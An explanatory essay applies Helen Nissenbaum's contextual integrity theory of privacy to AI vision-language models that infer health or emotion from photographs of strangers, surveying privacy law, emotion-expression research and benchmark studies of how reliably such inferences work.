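# Contextual integrity and AI inferences about health and emotion from public photographs

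## What is contextual integrity, and why would it apply to a photograph taken in public?

Contextual integrity (CI) is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, work or friendship. Nissenbaum developed it to address surveillance in public places, on which earlier theories offered little guidance. AI models that answer questions about photographs have since created a new form of this problem.

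Suppose a man on a railway platform photographs a woman he does not know. She is sitting on a bench in a winter coat with her eyes closed, her cheeks wet and one hand pressed to her stomach. He uploads the picture to a chatbot and asks, "What is wrong with her?" The chatbot might reply that she seems to be in pain, grieving or in the early months of pregnancy. Some people would say this does not invade her privacy, because she sat in view of other travellers and the chatbot used only what they could see. Others would say it does, because she showed the travellers her face and her coat but told none of them about a pregnancy or a death in the family. The two sides can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about what privacy protects.

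### What the model does with the picture

The chatbot in this example runs on a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, a neural network divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question together and generates an answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. Through training on very large numbers of pictures and texts, the model has learned which words tend to go with which visual patterns and with which other words. Wet cheeks therefore make "tears" likely, and a question about what is wrong makes "grieving" likely too.

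This procedure does not separate descriptions, such as "her eyes are closed", from state inferences, such as "she is exhausted", and one answer can contain both. A description reports what is visible, such as tears or a frown, without making a claim about the state behind it. A state inference is a conclusion about a person's health, bodily condition or emotion that goes beyond what the picture shows. Going from "her cheeks are wet" to "she is grieving" infers an emotional state, and going from "her hand is on her stomach" to "she is pregnant" infers a physiological one. A medical test can settle whether she is pregnant, but no comparable test exists for grief, on which the woman herself is probably the best witness. Pain and exhaustion are partly physiological and partly emotional.

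Description and inference are sometimes hard to separate. "She is crying" assumes that the water on her face is not rain. Some visible objects also have medical meaning. Reporting that a man uses a wheelchair describes the picture, but reporting that he has multiple sclerosis is a guess at a diagnosis. An inference remains an inference even when it is hedged, because "She may be pregnant" still gives the user an idea about her body that he did not get from the photograph alone.

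### The older view: what anyone can see is not private

For much of the twentieth century, theory and law would largely have supported the man on the platform. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) tried to explain why. Many theorists assumed that privacy belongs to a private realm, whether they meant the home, intimate relations or the citizen as against the state, so "privacy in public" sounded like a contradiction. They also faced what Nissenbaum called the "knock-down" argument, which appeals to other people's freedom. Someone who wears a red sweater downtown has freely exposed that fact, and she cannot ask passers-by to avert their eyes, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, because such demands would restrain their liberty for the sake of a trivial fact. Even Jeffrey Reiman, a philosopher who thought privacy essential to forming a conception of oneself,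 conceded that it includes no right "never to be seen even on a crowded street".

American courts reasoned similarly. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in rubbish left out for collection. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it accepted a police officer's observations of a man's greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. *United States v. Scott* (1992) is perhaps the closest to the present case. Tax agents had pieced together documents that the defendant had shredded, and a federal appeals court held that officials may apply "human ingenuity and scientific advances" to evidence they collect from the public domain. By that reasoning, a VLM that infers illness from a face counts as a scientific advance that officials may use.

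*Legal Rights of Photographers* cites similar guidance from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that pictures taken in public places "generally are not actionable". A passenger on a public bench also has little of the "solitude or seclusion" protected by the intrusion rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), an influential summary of American law. That rule makes a person liable for intentionally intruding on someone's solitude, seclusion or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

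Nissenbaum observed that the knock-down argument is persuasive partly because the information is innocuous, since almost any competing claim outweighs a claim to keep a trivial fact private. A pregnancy is not trivial, and the woman on the platform did not expose it the way someone out walking exposes her sweater. The argument therefore supports the chatbot's description of the photograph much better than it supports the inference.

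Nissenbaum's other explanation was that theorists could neglect privacy in public because people in public used to go largely unnoticed. She cited a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park but has no alibi: "Seen by hundreds, noticed by none." She also imagined a man going about his day on April 4, 1997. One person sees his blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him talking to his son's teacher, and a fourth notices him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer learns one fact about him and soon forgets it. Computers changed this by removing the practical limits on how much information anyone could record, how thoroughly they could analyse it and how long they could keep it.

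### From the 2004 article to the 2010 book

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, supplied the theory that the 1998 paper lacked and made public surveillance its central case. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that different spheres of social life distribute their goods by different principles, and concluded that public surveillance violates a right to privacy because it violates the norms of particular contexts.

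This early version contained two kinds of norms, which Zimmer (2005) explained with everyday cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what information may come up at all. A doctor may ask about a patient's body but not about her investments, while the reverse is true for a financial adviser. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. For example, a friend who hears about someone's sexual history may not repeat it to a third person. Zimmer's example for public places was Times Square, where it is still inappropriate to ask a bystander's name, even in the crowd.

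Nissenbaum's claims for the idea grew over the following years. Nissenbaum (2007) presented CI as a model for evaluating information flows and expressly not as a full definition of privacy. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) described the right to privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than a right to control that information or restrict access to it. The book also gave informational norms the more detailed structure that researchers use today. Even an opponent, the law professor Diamantis, called CI "a (the?) dominant academic theory of privacy" in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). Its supporters do have concerns about AI, however. According to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), participants at the field's own meeting repeatedly asked whether consent, regulation and even CI itself are sufficient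 for such dynamic and interconnected information systems.

### Appropriate flow and contextual norms

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most compact statement of the theory, in four theses. Each builds on the one before, and a reader may accept the early ones without accepting the later ones.

Thesis 1 is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum chose "flow" to describe information passing from one party to another because "share", "collect" and "disclose" all carry assumptions. The thesis contains no presumption in favour of secrecy. A patient who sends her doctor a photograph of a rash gives up no privacy. In Nissenbaum's view, people who speak of trading privacy for health or convenience have already defined privacy as stopping information. Under this theory, the chatbot's answer in the railway platform example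 does not violate privacy simply because it concerns health. If the woman fainted and a bystander told a paramedic that she had been clutching her stomach, few people would think he had wronged her.

Under Thesis 2, flows are appropriate when they conform to the informational norms of their context. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare or education, characterized by its roles, activities, purposes and values. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places. Two colleagues discussing a contract on a railway platform are in the sphere of work, while a passenger describing chest pains to a medic there is in the sphere of healthcare. Knowing only that someone was in public is therefore not enough to determine which norms apply.

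Norms in this sense may be explicit or implicit, strict or loose, and may or may not be backed by law. Nissenbaum's examples include the expectations that a good friend will not reveal the details of one's troubled marriage and that people will not ask co-workers about their salaries. Malkin (2023), who introduces CI to software engineers, adds that analysts have to find norms in the world and cannot derive them from first principles. One person's opinion does not make a norm, and norms may conflict. Reiman, despite his concessions about crowded streets, included not asking about things that are none of one's business among the practices that make up privacy. Asking a stranger whether she is pregnant would break such a norm. The man with the chatbot gets an answer to the same question without asking her.

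Thesis 2 also distinguishes CI from "notice and choice", the approach familiar from websites, under which any practice respects privacy as long as the company announced it and the user agreed. CI allows for consent, but whether a flow is appropriate depends on substantive norms, not just on notice and agreement. In any case, the woman on the platform was not notified and did not agree to anything.

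### The five parameters

According to Thesis 3, a complete informational norm specifies five parameters, and so does a complete description of any flow tested against it. The table compares a familiar norm, that schools must tell parents how their children are progressing, with the platform photograph.

| Parameter | What it specifies | School report | Platform photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the information is about | The pupil | The woman on the bench |
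| Sender | Who passes it on | The school | The man who uploads the picture, or the chatbot's operator, which returns the answer |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The parents | The operator for the picture; the man, a stranger to her, for the answer |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | Academic progress | Her appearance; a possible pregnancy, illness or grief |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it may pass, or does pass | The school has a duty to report | Without her knowledge or consent |

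The photograph's column is harder to fill in than the school's because it contains two transfers, one of a picture and one of a conclusion. Theorists can reasonably question whether drawing the conclusion counts as a flow of information.

Contextual integrity identifies the subject, sender and recipient by role, such as teacher, customer or police officer, rather than as named individuals. A doctor who is also a friend may receive the same news in either role, but the expectations differ. Changing one value is often enough to change whether a flow is appropriate. In the lecture slides *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) replaces "schools" with "universities" in the norm about academic progress and asks whether the children's permission is then needed. Similarly, in the platform case, sharing the guess that the woman is pregnant with her employer is different from sharing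 it with her sister.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, although everyone knows examples of it, such as consent, confidentiality, notice, a warrant, purchase, coercion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to answer people who defend a video camera in the street on the ground that any passer-by could see what it records. People on a street can generally see those who can see them. A camera ends this reciprocity because the people it films can't see who is watching. The information type and the subject may be the same as before, but a transmission principle has changed, and an observer who asks only whether the scene was public will miss the change.

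The photograph on the platform removes reciprocity even more thoroughly. A woman who notices a stranger staring can stare back, turn away, wipe her face or move to another bench, but she can't respond in these ways to a man who studies her picture at home that evening, or to the company whose computers process it. Nissenbaum's point establishes that something has changed, "at the very least", but it doesn't settle whether the change is wrong.

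The same method distinguishes other cases that the older view treats alike. Ten shoppers who each glance into someone's trolley on different days differ from one party who records the contents every time, and a Google Street View car differs from a passer-by who photographs the same house. The 2025 slides apply the point to faces. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has scraped more than 30 billion photographs from social media and other public websites, and over 2,400 American law enforcement agencies have used its service. Clearview's privacy policy calls the photographs "publicly available". In CI terms, that phrase describes how easily the company could get the pictures, not which recipients people had in mind when they posted them.

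The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the recipient's use of the information to the five parameters, and in 2019 she wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". Malkin thinks that roles can partly account for use, since a company that receives voice recordings in order to answer questions takes on a different role when it uses them for advertising. Schaub (2026) has presented a proposal, developed with Kat Roemmich and Kirsten Martin, to make purpose an explicit sixth parameter. The platform case gives some support for adding purpose. The man may want to know whether to call for help, or he may want to amuse his friends. The subject, sender, recipient, information type and absence of consent are the same either way, unless we describe him as a rescuer in the first case and a gossip in the second, which would make his purpose part of his role.

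### Why existing norms get the benefit of the doubt

An entrenched norm is an established expectation about which information flows are proper in a context. Under CI, a new practice that breaks such a norm is a prima facie violation of privacy, and its defender has to show that the practice is better. Nissenbaum justifies this presumption by arguing that entrenched norms usually reflect a settled balance between the interests of many parties and the aims of the context. A norm about who may learn of an illness, for example, already reflects the needs of patients, doctors, families and the public. Overriding it for a single interest risks upsetting a balance that took a long time to reach.

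She gives two reasons for not treating such norms as final. Many new flows are highly beneficial, and a theory that always favored custom would rule them out. Such a theory would also only describe what people expect, with no way to judge those expectations unjust. Thesis 4 therefore subjects the norms to a moral evaluation with three layers: the interests of the affected parties, general ethical and political values, and the functions, purposes and values of the context.

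For the photograph, the layer of interests would involve weighing the woman's possible embarrassment, or the loss of her job if the guess reached her employer, against the man's curiosity or concern. General values include her autonomy and fair treatment, but also his freedom to think and speak about what he sees. CI differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits because it also considers the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum's example is medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away altogether, which harms their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of healthcare as well as the individual patient. The same reasoning can also go against the individual, e.g., when public health officials need reports of an infectious disease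 to contain it.

Critics might object that norms become entrenched because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum grants that the settled accommodation may be, at best, a naïve ideal, but she hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention". It is also unclear what norm strangers on a platform have settled on. People came to accept that anyone may look at anyone at a time when a look revealed little and the onlooker soon forgot it. If those limits were part of the norm, the permission to look does not obviously extend to a machine that returns a medical guess, and the presumption favours the woman. It favours the man if the norm was simply that people may draw whatever conclusions they can from what they see.

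Sometimes no norm covers a practice. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this a lacuna in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. In the 2010 book, the evaluator compares a new practice with the established one it disrupts. By 2019 Nissenbaum had come across so many practices without a reasonable precursor that she stopped requiring the comparison. An evaluator may now describe the flow by its five parameters and go directly to interests, values and the purposes of the context.

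## What can models infer about health and emotion from a photograph, and how reliably?

CI's moral evaluation requires weighing the woman's interests against the man's, which depends partly on how often an answer such as "she is in the early months of pregnancy" is right. A correct guess may expose her, while a wrong one may attribute to her an illness or a loss she has not had, and people may still act on it. Researchers have tested some of these inferences closely and others hardly at all. VLMs can now agree with onlookers about the emotion on a face roughly as well as onlookers agree with each other, but that does not establish what the person felt. The strongest results on health come from patients' portraits and sets of personal photographs, which are not much like a single snapshot of a stranger.

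### The cues in a picture

The photograph from the platform offers several kinds of evidence. The woman's eyes are closed, her cheeks are wet, and her hand is on her stomach. She might also look pale or flushed, or have a rash. A pharmacy bag on the bench would point to treatment, as would a medical device such as a plaster cast or an insulin pump. The setting matters too, since the same face suggests different things at a hospital stop and outside a stadium. If the man adds a caption, such as "she just came out of the clinic", his suspicion becomes part of the evidence the model processes.

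The model connects these cues through associations it learned in training. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that concluded from a football team's logo on a dormitory wall, with no person visible, that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. Such associations can be sound, but they reflect what people tend to write next to pictures. Someone who captions a photograph "exhausted" may never have asked the person in it how they felt. A model trained on many such captions learns which faces people call exhausted, even though the people pictured may not have been.

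How reliably a model can infer health or emotion from a photograph depends on the claim. A sharp enough photograph can show whether someone is wearing a nasal cannula, a thin tube that delivers oxygen through the nostrils. A model can then infer with little guesswork that the wearer needs extra oxygen, but not which disease causes the need, because pneumonia, chronic lung disease and heart failure can all create it. Depression is much harder to infer because it involves no device and no particular appearance, and people may smile for a camera while depressed or stare at the floor while contented. A better camera or model may detect a cannula that was missed, but neither can detect a mood that left no trace in the picture. Pregnancy becomes easier to infer over time, from invisible in the early weeks to fairly obvious near the end.

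A model's own explanation is weak evidence of which cues it used. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models infer personal attributes, such as gender and income, from 508 everyday videos, and compared the objects the models cited with the objects that affected accuracy. The two matched well for gender, but the link was weak for some other attributes, and mobile phones lowered accuracy even when a model cited them as important. So if the chatbot explains that a hand on the stomach suggests pregnancy, the man cannot be sure that the hand produced the answer.

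### Do facial movements reveal feelings?

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined what they call the common view, that an observer can readily tell a person's emotion from her facial movements. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that a facial configuration is a diagnostic sign of an emotion only if people dependably make it when they have the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity), and if both patterns hold across situations and cultures (generalizability).

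A meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants, measured how often people make the facial expression expected for an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional events on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People scowl in anger and frown in sadness more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else with their faces.

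The chatbot has to reason in the opposite direction, from the face to the feeling, so it matters how often people make the face without the feeling. Most published studies did not report this rate, but Barrett and colleagues give examples that cast doubt on this inference. People who are not happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, the smile with raised cheeks and wrinkled eye corners that supposedly marks genuine happiness. People scowl in confusion and concentration as well as in anger. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently took the wide-eyed, gasping face that the common view assigns to fear as a sign that someone meant to attack.

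Much of the support for the common view comes from experiments in which participants match a posed face to a word from a short list. Barrett and colleagues object that a list of six emotions excludes answers such as pain, illness or gas. When experimenters offered other options, participants called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" and gasping faces "pained". A woman with closed eyes and a hand on her stomach may well be in physical pain, but a test limited to the six emotions could not count that answer as correct.

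According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and other emotion researchers thought this criticism was aimed at a view that few scientists still hold. They replied that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they do not match six basic emotions one to one. They proposed measuring body movements, voice and head position along with the face to capture responses such as an embarrassed smile.

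*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports a study of people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience, and the researchers could predict the average experience of each video very accurately from viewers' expressions. Facial movements largely had the same meanings across the cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan.

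That result concerns averages, though, and the same study found that expressions varied widely between individuals. If most viewers of a clip smile, a researcher can tell that it amused people in general, because a few embarrassed smiles hardly change the average. For the man on the platform, there is only one expression from one moment, so there is nothing to average. Both camps can therefore be right about their own data, but Barrett and colleagues' findings are more relevant to his question.

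In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers studied photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Participants rated the scenarios on 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People also interpreted the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. A photograph leaves out movement too. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, stress that the face is never static and acts together with muscles throughout the body. In a single photograph, the closed eyes of the woman on the bench could mean that she is asleep, in pain or blinking.

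Some emotions may have no characteristic facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, along with pride and shame, which people show with the body and not the face. There is better evidence that people can tell from a face whether someone's state is pleasant or unpleasant. They did so reliably in several studies of small-scale societies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, even where they did not pick out the expected emotion. "She seems upset" is therefore a safer answer than "she is grieving", although both would be wrong if she were crying with relief.

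### Tests of vision-language models on emotion

Any test of emotion reading needs a way to decide which answers are correct. Researchers can ask the person in the picture what she felt, ask onlookers what she appears to feel, or have someone act an emotion and treat the intended emotion as correct. Only the first approach measures what the person felt, and it does so imperfectly, because people can be unaware of an emotion or lack the words for it. Barrett and colleagues also found no bodily or brain measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so they prefer the term "agreement" to "accuracy".

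Accuracy scores for dedicated emotion software depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. Programs such as FaceReader detect the movements of particular facial muscles and translate combinations of them into emotion words. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* describes a coding scheme in which raised inner brows, lowered brows and lowered lip corners together typically count as sadness. *Overconfident, but angry at least* reports that FaceReader correctly classified 88% of the pictures in two standard sets, compared with 85% for human participants. The people in such sets are displaying particular expressions for research, so the score measures how well the program recognises a displayed expression, but not how often people in public, for example on a railway platform, display what they feel.

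For current VLMs, the most detailed recent test is that of Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They used 2,500 computer-generated portraits, on which four psychology experts had rated 40 emotions from 0 (absent) to 7 (maximal). The measure was weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

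κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 7 against 0 counts 49 times as much as a rating of 1 against 0. Kappa is 1 when the ratings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

Agreement among the experts themselves was only 0.20 across all 40 emotions. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at the maximum of 7, while two others saw none. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, including anger, amusement and surprise, agreement between pairs of experts was 0.468. Eleven open-weight VLMs averaged 0.425 on these five when Hallmen and colleagues scored their written answers. The average rose to 0.553 when the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". With this scoring, every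 model agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. Only one model beat a stricter standard, which was how closely the average of three experts agreed with the fourth.

These figures correct an earlier conclusion that VLMs read such faces little better than chance. The results are also sensitive to how the question is asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about zero when the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 under a different prompt that did not. But the answer key consists entirely of onlookers' labels, because the portraits are computer-generated and there were no real subjects to ask how they felt. On photographs of real people posing expressions, the gain from the new scoring was small and differed between models.

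Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested models on footage of real people at work, again comparing the models' answers with onlookers' descriptions. In their first study, 60 annotators described the emotions of people in 36 videos of handovers between a human and a robot. Each model was scored by the cosine similarity between its descriptions and the annotators', which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860, and an older system that combined a facial emotion classifier with an object detector scored 0.771. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, since the older system scored 0.771 with outputs as bare as "neutral person, scissors, chair".

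Gemini's advantage came largely from its use of the surroundings. When Hong and colleagues restricted both systems to a single emotion word, Gemini's lead shrank to 0.808 against 0.799, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini remained significantly better on the objects in the scene. This fits the problem in the paper's title, that software analyzing a face in isolation may mistake a frown of concentration for anger.

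In the second study, 40 people packed sweets with the help of a delivery robot that the researchers had programmed to stop too far away. In one condition the robot gave a scripted apology, and in another it adapted the apology to the emotion that Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred from a recording of the participant. Participants preferred the adaptive robot, but this does not show that Gemini's inferences were correct, since people may like a tailored apology even when it is based on a wrong guess.

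The first study also gives a reason to doubt a model's reassurance, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions were more positive than the human annotators' by an average of 0.583 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Hong and colleagues count the positive direction in Gemini's favour because the older system had erred towards negative readings, but Gemini's average deviation from the annotators was larger. In one video, an onlooker saw concern and slight anxiety, while Gemini's description mentioned only concentration. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* also found a positivity bias in models that chose from a fixed list of emotions that people had acted out. A chatbot with this bias might miss signs of distress.

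Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, tested whether models recognise the emotion that a picture evokes in viewers. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for how pleasant an image was and 0.72 for how arousing it was. Neither test measures how well models infer the emotions of the person in a photograph. For example, a photograph of a child laughing in a ruined street may make viewers sad, and a model could predict their sadness without identifying the child's mood.

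### Health from a face

A laboratory test or medical record can often show whether a health inference is right. Most illnesses have no lasting effect on appearance, but some conditions do. Down syndrome and certain other genetic syndromes shape the face from birth, so a clinician can suspect one from a person's face and then use a genetic test to confirm it or rule it out.

FaceAge is a neural network that estimates age from a picture of the face. Its developers trained it on 58,851 healthy people and validated it in 4,906 patients with cancer, according to *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*. The key measure is the gap between estimated and actual age. *Skin aging* reports that, on average, the patients looked 4.79 years older than they were, and that the estimate helped to predict outcomes in several types of cancer.

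Doctors had already diagnosed these patients with cancer, and FaceAge only added information about their prognosis. The average gap between the patients' apparent and real ages is also of limited use for judging one face. DEX, another model that estimates age, errs by about four years on average even on curated pictures, which is nearly as much as that gap. Someone who looks five years older than she is may be ill, or she may have spent a lot of time in the sun.

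*Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* used a face-age model to study people with early-stage lung cancer. The model mainly suits people aged 60 or older, because its developers concentrated on that range, so it would be of little use for a young woman when someone wants to know whether she is pregnant. The patients were mostly White and attended clinics in a single state, and the researchers did not account for cosmetic procedures or sun exposure.

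In *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to find facial features that distinguish patients with cancer from other people, a task closer to diagnosis. They compared patients' pictures with photographs from MegaAge, a public collection of faces, matching the groups by age and sex and removing the backgrounds. The two sets could still differ in camera, lighting and image quality, so a network trained on them may learn to recognise where a picture came from. It would be fairer to photograph both groups under the same conditions.

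Standardised pictures make such research easier. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* used mugshots, and adding a side view to the frontal one improved its models' estimates. A stranger's snapshot rarely offers a frontal view in even light, let alone a second angle. Barrett and colleagues report that automated systems for detecting facial muscle movements matched human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit frontal faces in controlled poses. On less constrained images in a 2017 competition, accuracy fell below 83%, and a score that combines false alarms with missed movements fell below 0.65 out of 1. Newer systems may do better, but a winter coat and a turned head still hide parts of the body and face.

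None of these studies tested whether a model can tell from one casual photograph that a stranger is pregnant, exhausted or depressed. A model's success at estimating a cancer patient's prognosis from a portrait does not show that it can make these judgments. Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false positives if used on whole crowds.

### Surroundings, photo collections and linked records

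Tömekçe and colleagues studied how much models can infer from everything else in people's pictures. They collected images from the discussion site Reddit and tested whether seven models could infer eight things: the poster's sex, age, occupation, income, education, marital status and place of residence, and where the picture was taken. GPT-4V, the strongest model, reached 77.6% accuracy overall, with 94.5% on sex and 46.3% on income.

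The researchers deliberately chose images in which the clues lay in something other than people, though the 77.6% figure is sometimes taken as evidence of how well models read people. Only 9.7% of the labels came from images that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. Health was not among the attributes, and the researchers left out mental health on ethical grounds. They recorded a label only when they could infer the attribute from the picture and the user's comments did not contradict it. The figure is therefore a success rate for pictures known to contain usable clues, and accuracy on arbitrary pictures would probably be lower.

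*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included health among the categories it tested. It used ten photographs for each of 251 volunteers, who supplied the correct answers about themselves, to test HolmesEye, a system that combines several AI models. In the health category, the best version scored 89.8 out of 100, against 78.9 for human participants who studied the same kind of photo sets and could use search engines. Having volunteers supply the answers is a strength of this design, since most of the emotion tests relied on onlookers' judgments.

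The 89.8 is the average of three scores, for hygiene habits, daily routines and health status. Health status alone scored 87.8. Liu and colleagues scored these attributes by how close each guess was to the volunteer's own answer, so a near miss still earned much of the credit. A system that guessed ordinary health for everyone would therefore score well if most volunteers were in ordinary health. A high score for general health status also does not mean that the system could identify a specific disease.

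The volunteers' pictures were also more helpful than those a stranger with a phone would get, because Liu and colleagues asked for photographs that subtly reflected the volunteers' attributes. Some volunteers substituted similar pictures from public sources for their own. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of photographs. In a simpler setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7 across all attributes with ten photographs but only 62.2 with five, the fewest the researchers tried. The average would presumably be even lower with one photograph.

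Video shows movement and sequence that a single picture cannot. Zhang and colleagues found that models inferred personal attributes from everyday videos more accurately than human participants did, and they attribute part of this advantage to behaviour that unfolds over time. The videos came from 58 contributors who had already published them online. A minute of someone cooking or walking to work contains far more evidence than the platform photograph, so these results do not apply directly to it either.

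In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 50 VLMs could work out that scattered pieces of information belong to the same person. They invented 40 people and created ten images and a written description for each, with faces, names, addresses and other details that a model could connect. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, got 87% of these tasks right. GPT-5 got only 46%, mainly because it refused 45% of the requests. It was right in 91% of the cases it answered.

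MultiPriv includes medical information, and its reasoning tasks test whether a model can connect a detail with the right person, for example by linking a face in one image and a name in another to the same profile. A model can succeed at the benchmark without diagnosing anyone from a face. If the woman on the platform had once posted a picture of a prescription under her own name, a system that matched her face to that account could infer something about her illness without detecting any symptom in the photograph. That inference might be far more reliable than a guess from her wet cheeks, because it would be based on a record.

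## Is drawing an inference an information flow at all?

The chatbot's guess raises a difficulty for CI that greater accuracy would not remove, whether the guess comes from an old prescription or from wet cheeks. CI judges information that passes from one party to another. The man on the platform sent the chatbot's operator a photograph, but he did not know of a pregnancy, and the woman had not announced one. Holder (2020) defines an inference as information that someone can reasonably predict from existing data, as when a person sees bright sunshine through the window and concludes that it is hot outside. Nobody told that person the temperature. If an inference has no sender, one of CI's five parameters is empty, and a company could argue that it received a harmless picture under an acceptable norm and then only analyzed it.

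### The data chain

Nissenbaum took up this problem in 2019 with the metaphor of a food chain. In a data chain, higher-order data depends on lower-order data as a predator depends on its prey. One of her illustrations comes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party remarks that the first person who confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that this guest is a murderer, although neither speaker said so.

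Her other main example is the American department store Target, which analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. According to Holder, the company estimated a customer's trimester and due date to send her coupons just before she started buying new things. *Origin Privacy*, by Nissenbaum, Benthall and colleagues, notes that the signs may have included scent-free hand lotion and vitamins. The listener at the party needed only two remarks and some logic, whereas Target needed the records of many other customers to learn which purchases tend to go with pregnancy, and its conclusion was only probable. A VLM's guess about a stranger is much more like Target's inference than the listener's.

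"Higher" and "lower" are relative terms. An illness inferred from a photograph is higher than the photograph and lower than an insurance score calculated from the illness. The last inference in such a chain may also produce a new category, such as "rural everlasting", a label data brokers invented for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Nissenbaum sees little reason to treat such a label differently from "heart disease", because both sort people into classes for different treatment. By the same reasoning, a company could not avoid CI's requirements by having its model output a "vitality score" instead of an illness.

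Nissenbaum holds that an inference can fall under the theory even though nobody sent the information. If the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, she argues, Facebook also may not work it out from the user's friends. This is a sensible reading of what people expect, but it stretches her idea of flow as passage between parties, because it applies the norm to what a company comes to know by any means. Munch and Mainz take this step more openly in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, where they treat inference as one way of "accessing" information. They suggest that a right to contextual integrity could cover information that others share or access against social norms, but they leave open whether it does cover inferences.

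### Which norms govern the conclusion?

Suppose the woman's skin has a yellow tinge in the photograph and the chatbot suggests that she has a liver disease. The norms for the source data might also apply to the conclusion. Nissenbaum considers this the prevailing logic in business and regulation. If a medical insurer buys a fitness-tracking company, it may handle its predictions about customers' hearts under the loose rules that covered their step counts. By this logic, since anyone on the platform may look at a passenger's face, anyone, including her employer, could also be told that she may have a liver disease.

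The norms for the conclusion might instead apply to its source. Information about vitamins and toiletries would then deserve the protection that people expect for a pregnancy, and the photograph would deserve the protection of a medical record. So would a tourist's snapshot with the woman in the background, since a good enough system might infer some illness from almost any face. Nissenbaum and colleagues call the general form of this rule unworkable because, if nobody may share information that could reveal a pregnancy, sharing any piece of data may violate privacy.

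Nissenbaum holds that the new flow needs its own evaluation, regardless of the logic or statistics that produced the information. The norms for photographs of strangers still apply to the photograph. The suggestion of liver disease is health information flowing to someone the woman doesn't know, and an evaluator should treat it as such whether it came from her skin, her medical file or an indiscreet nurse.

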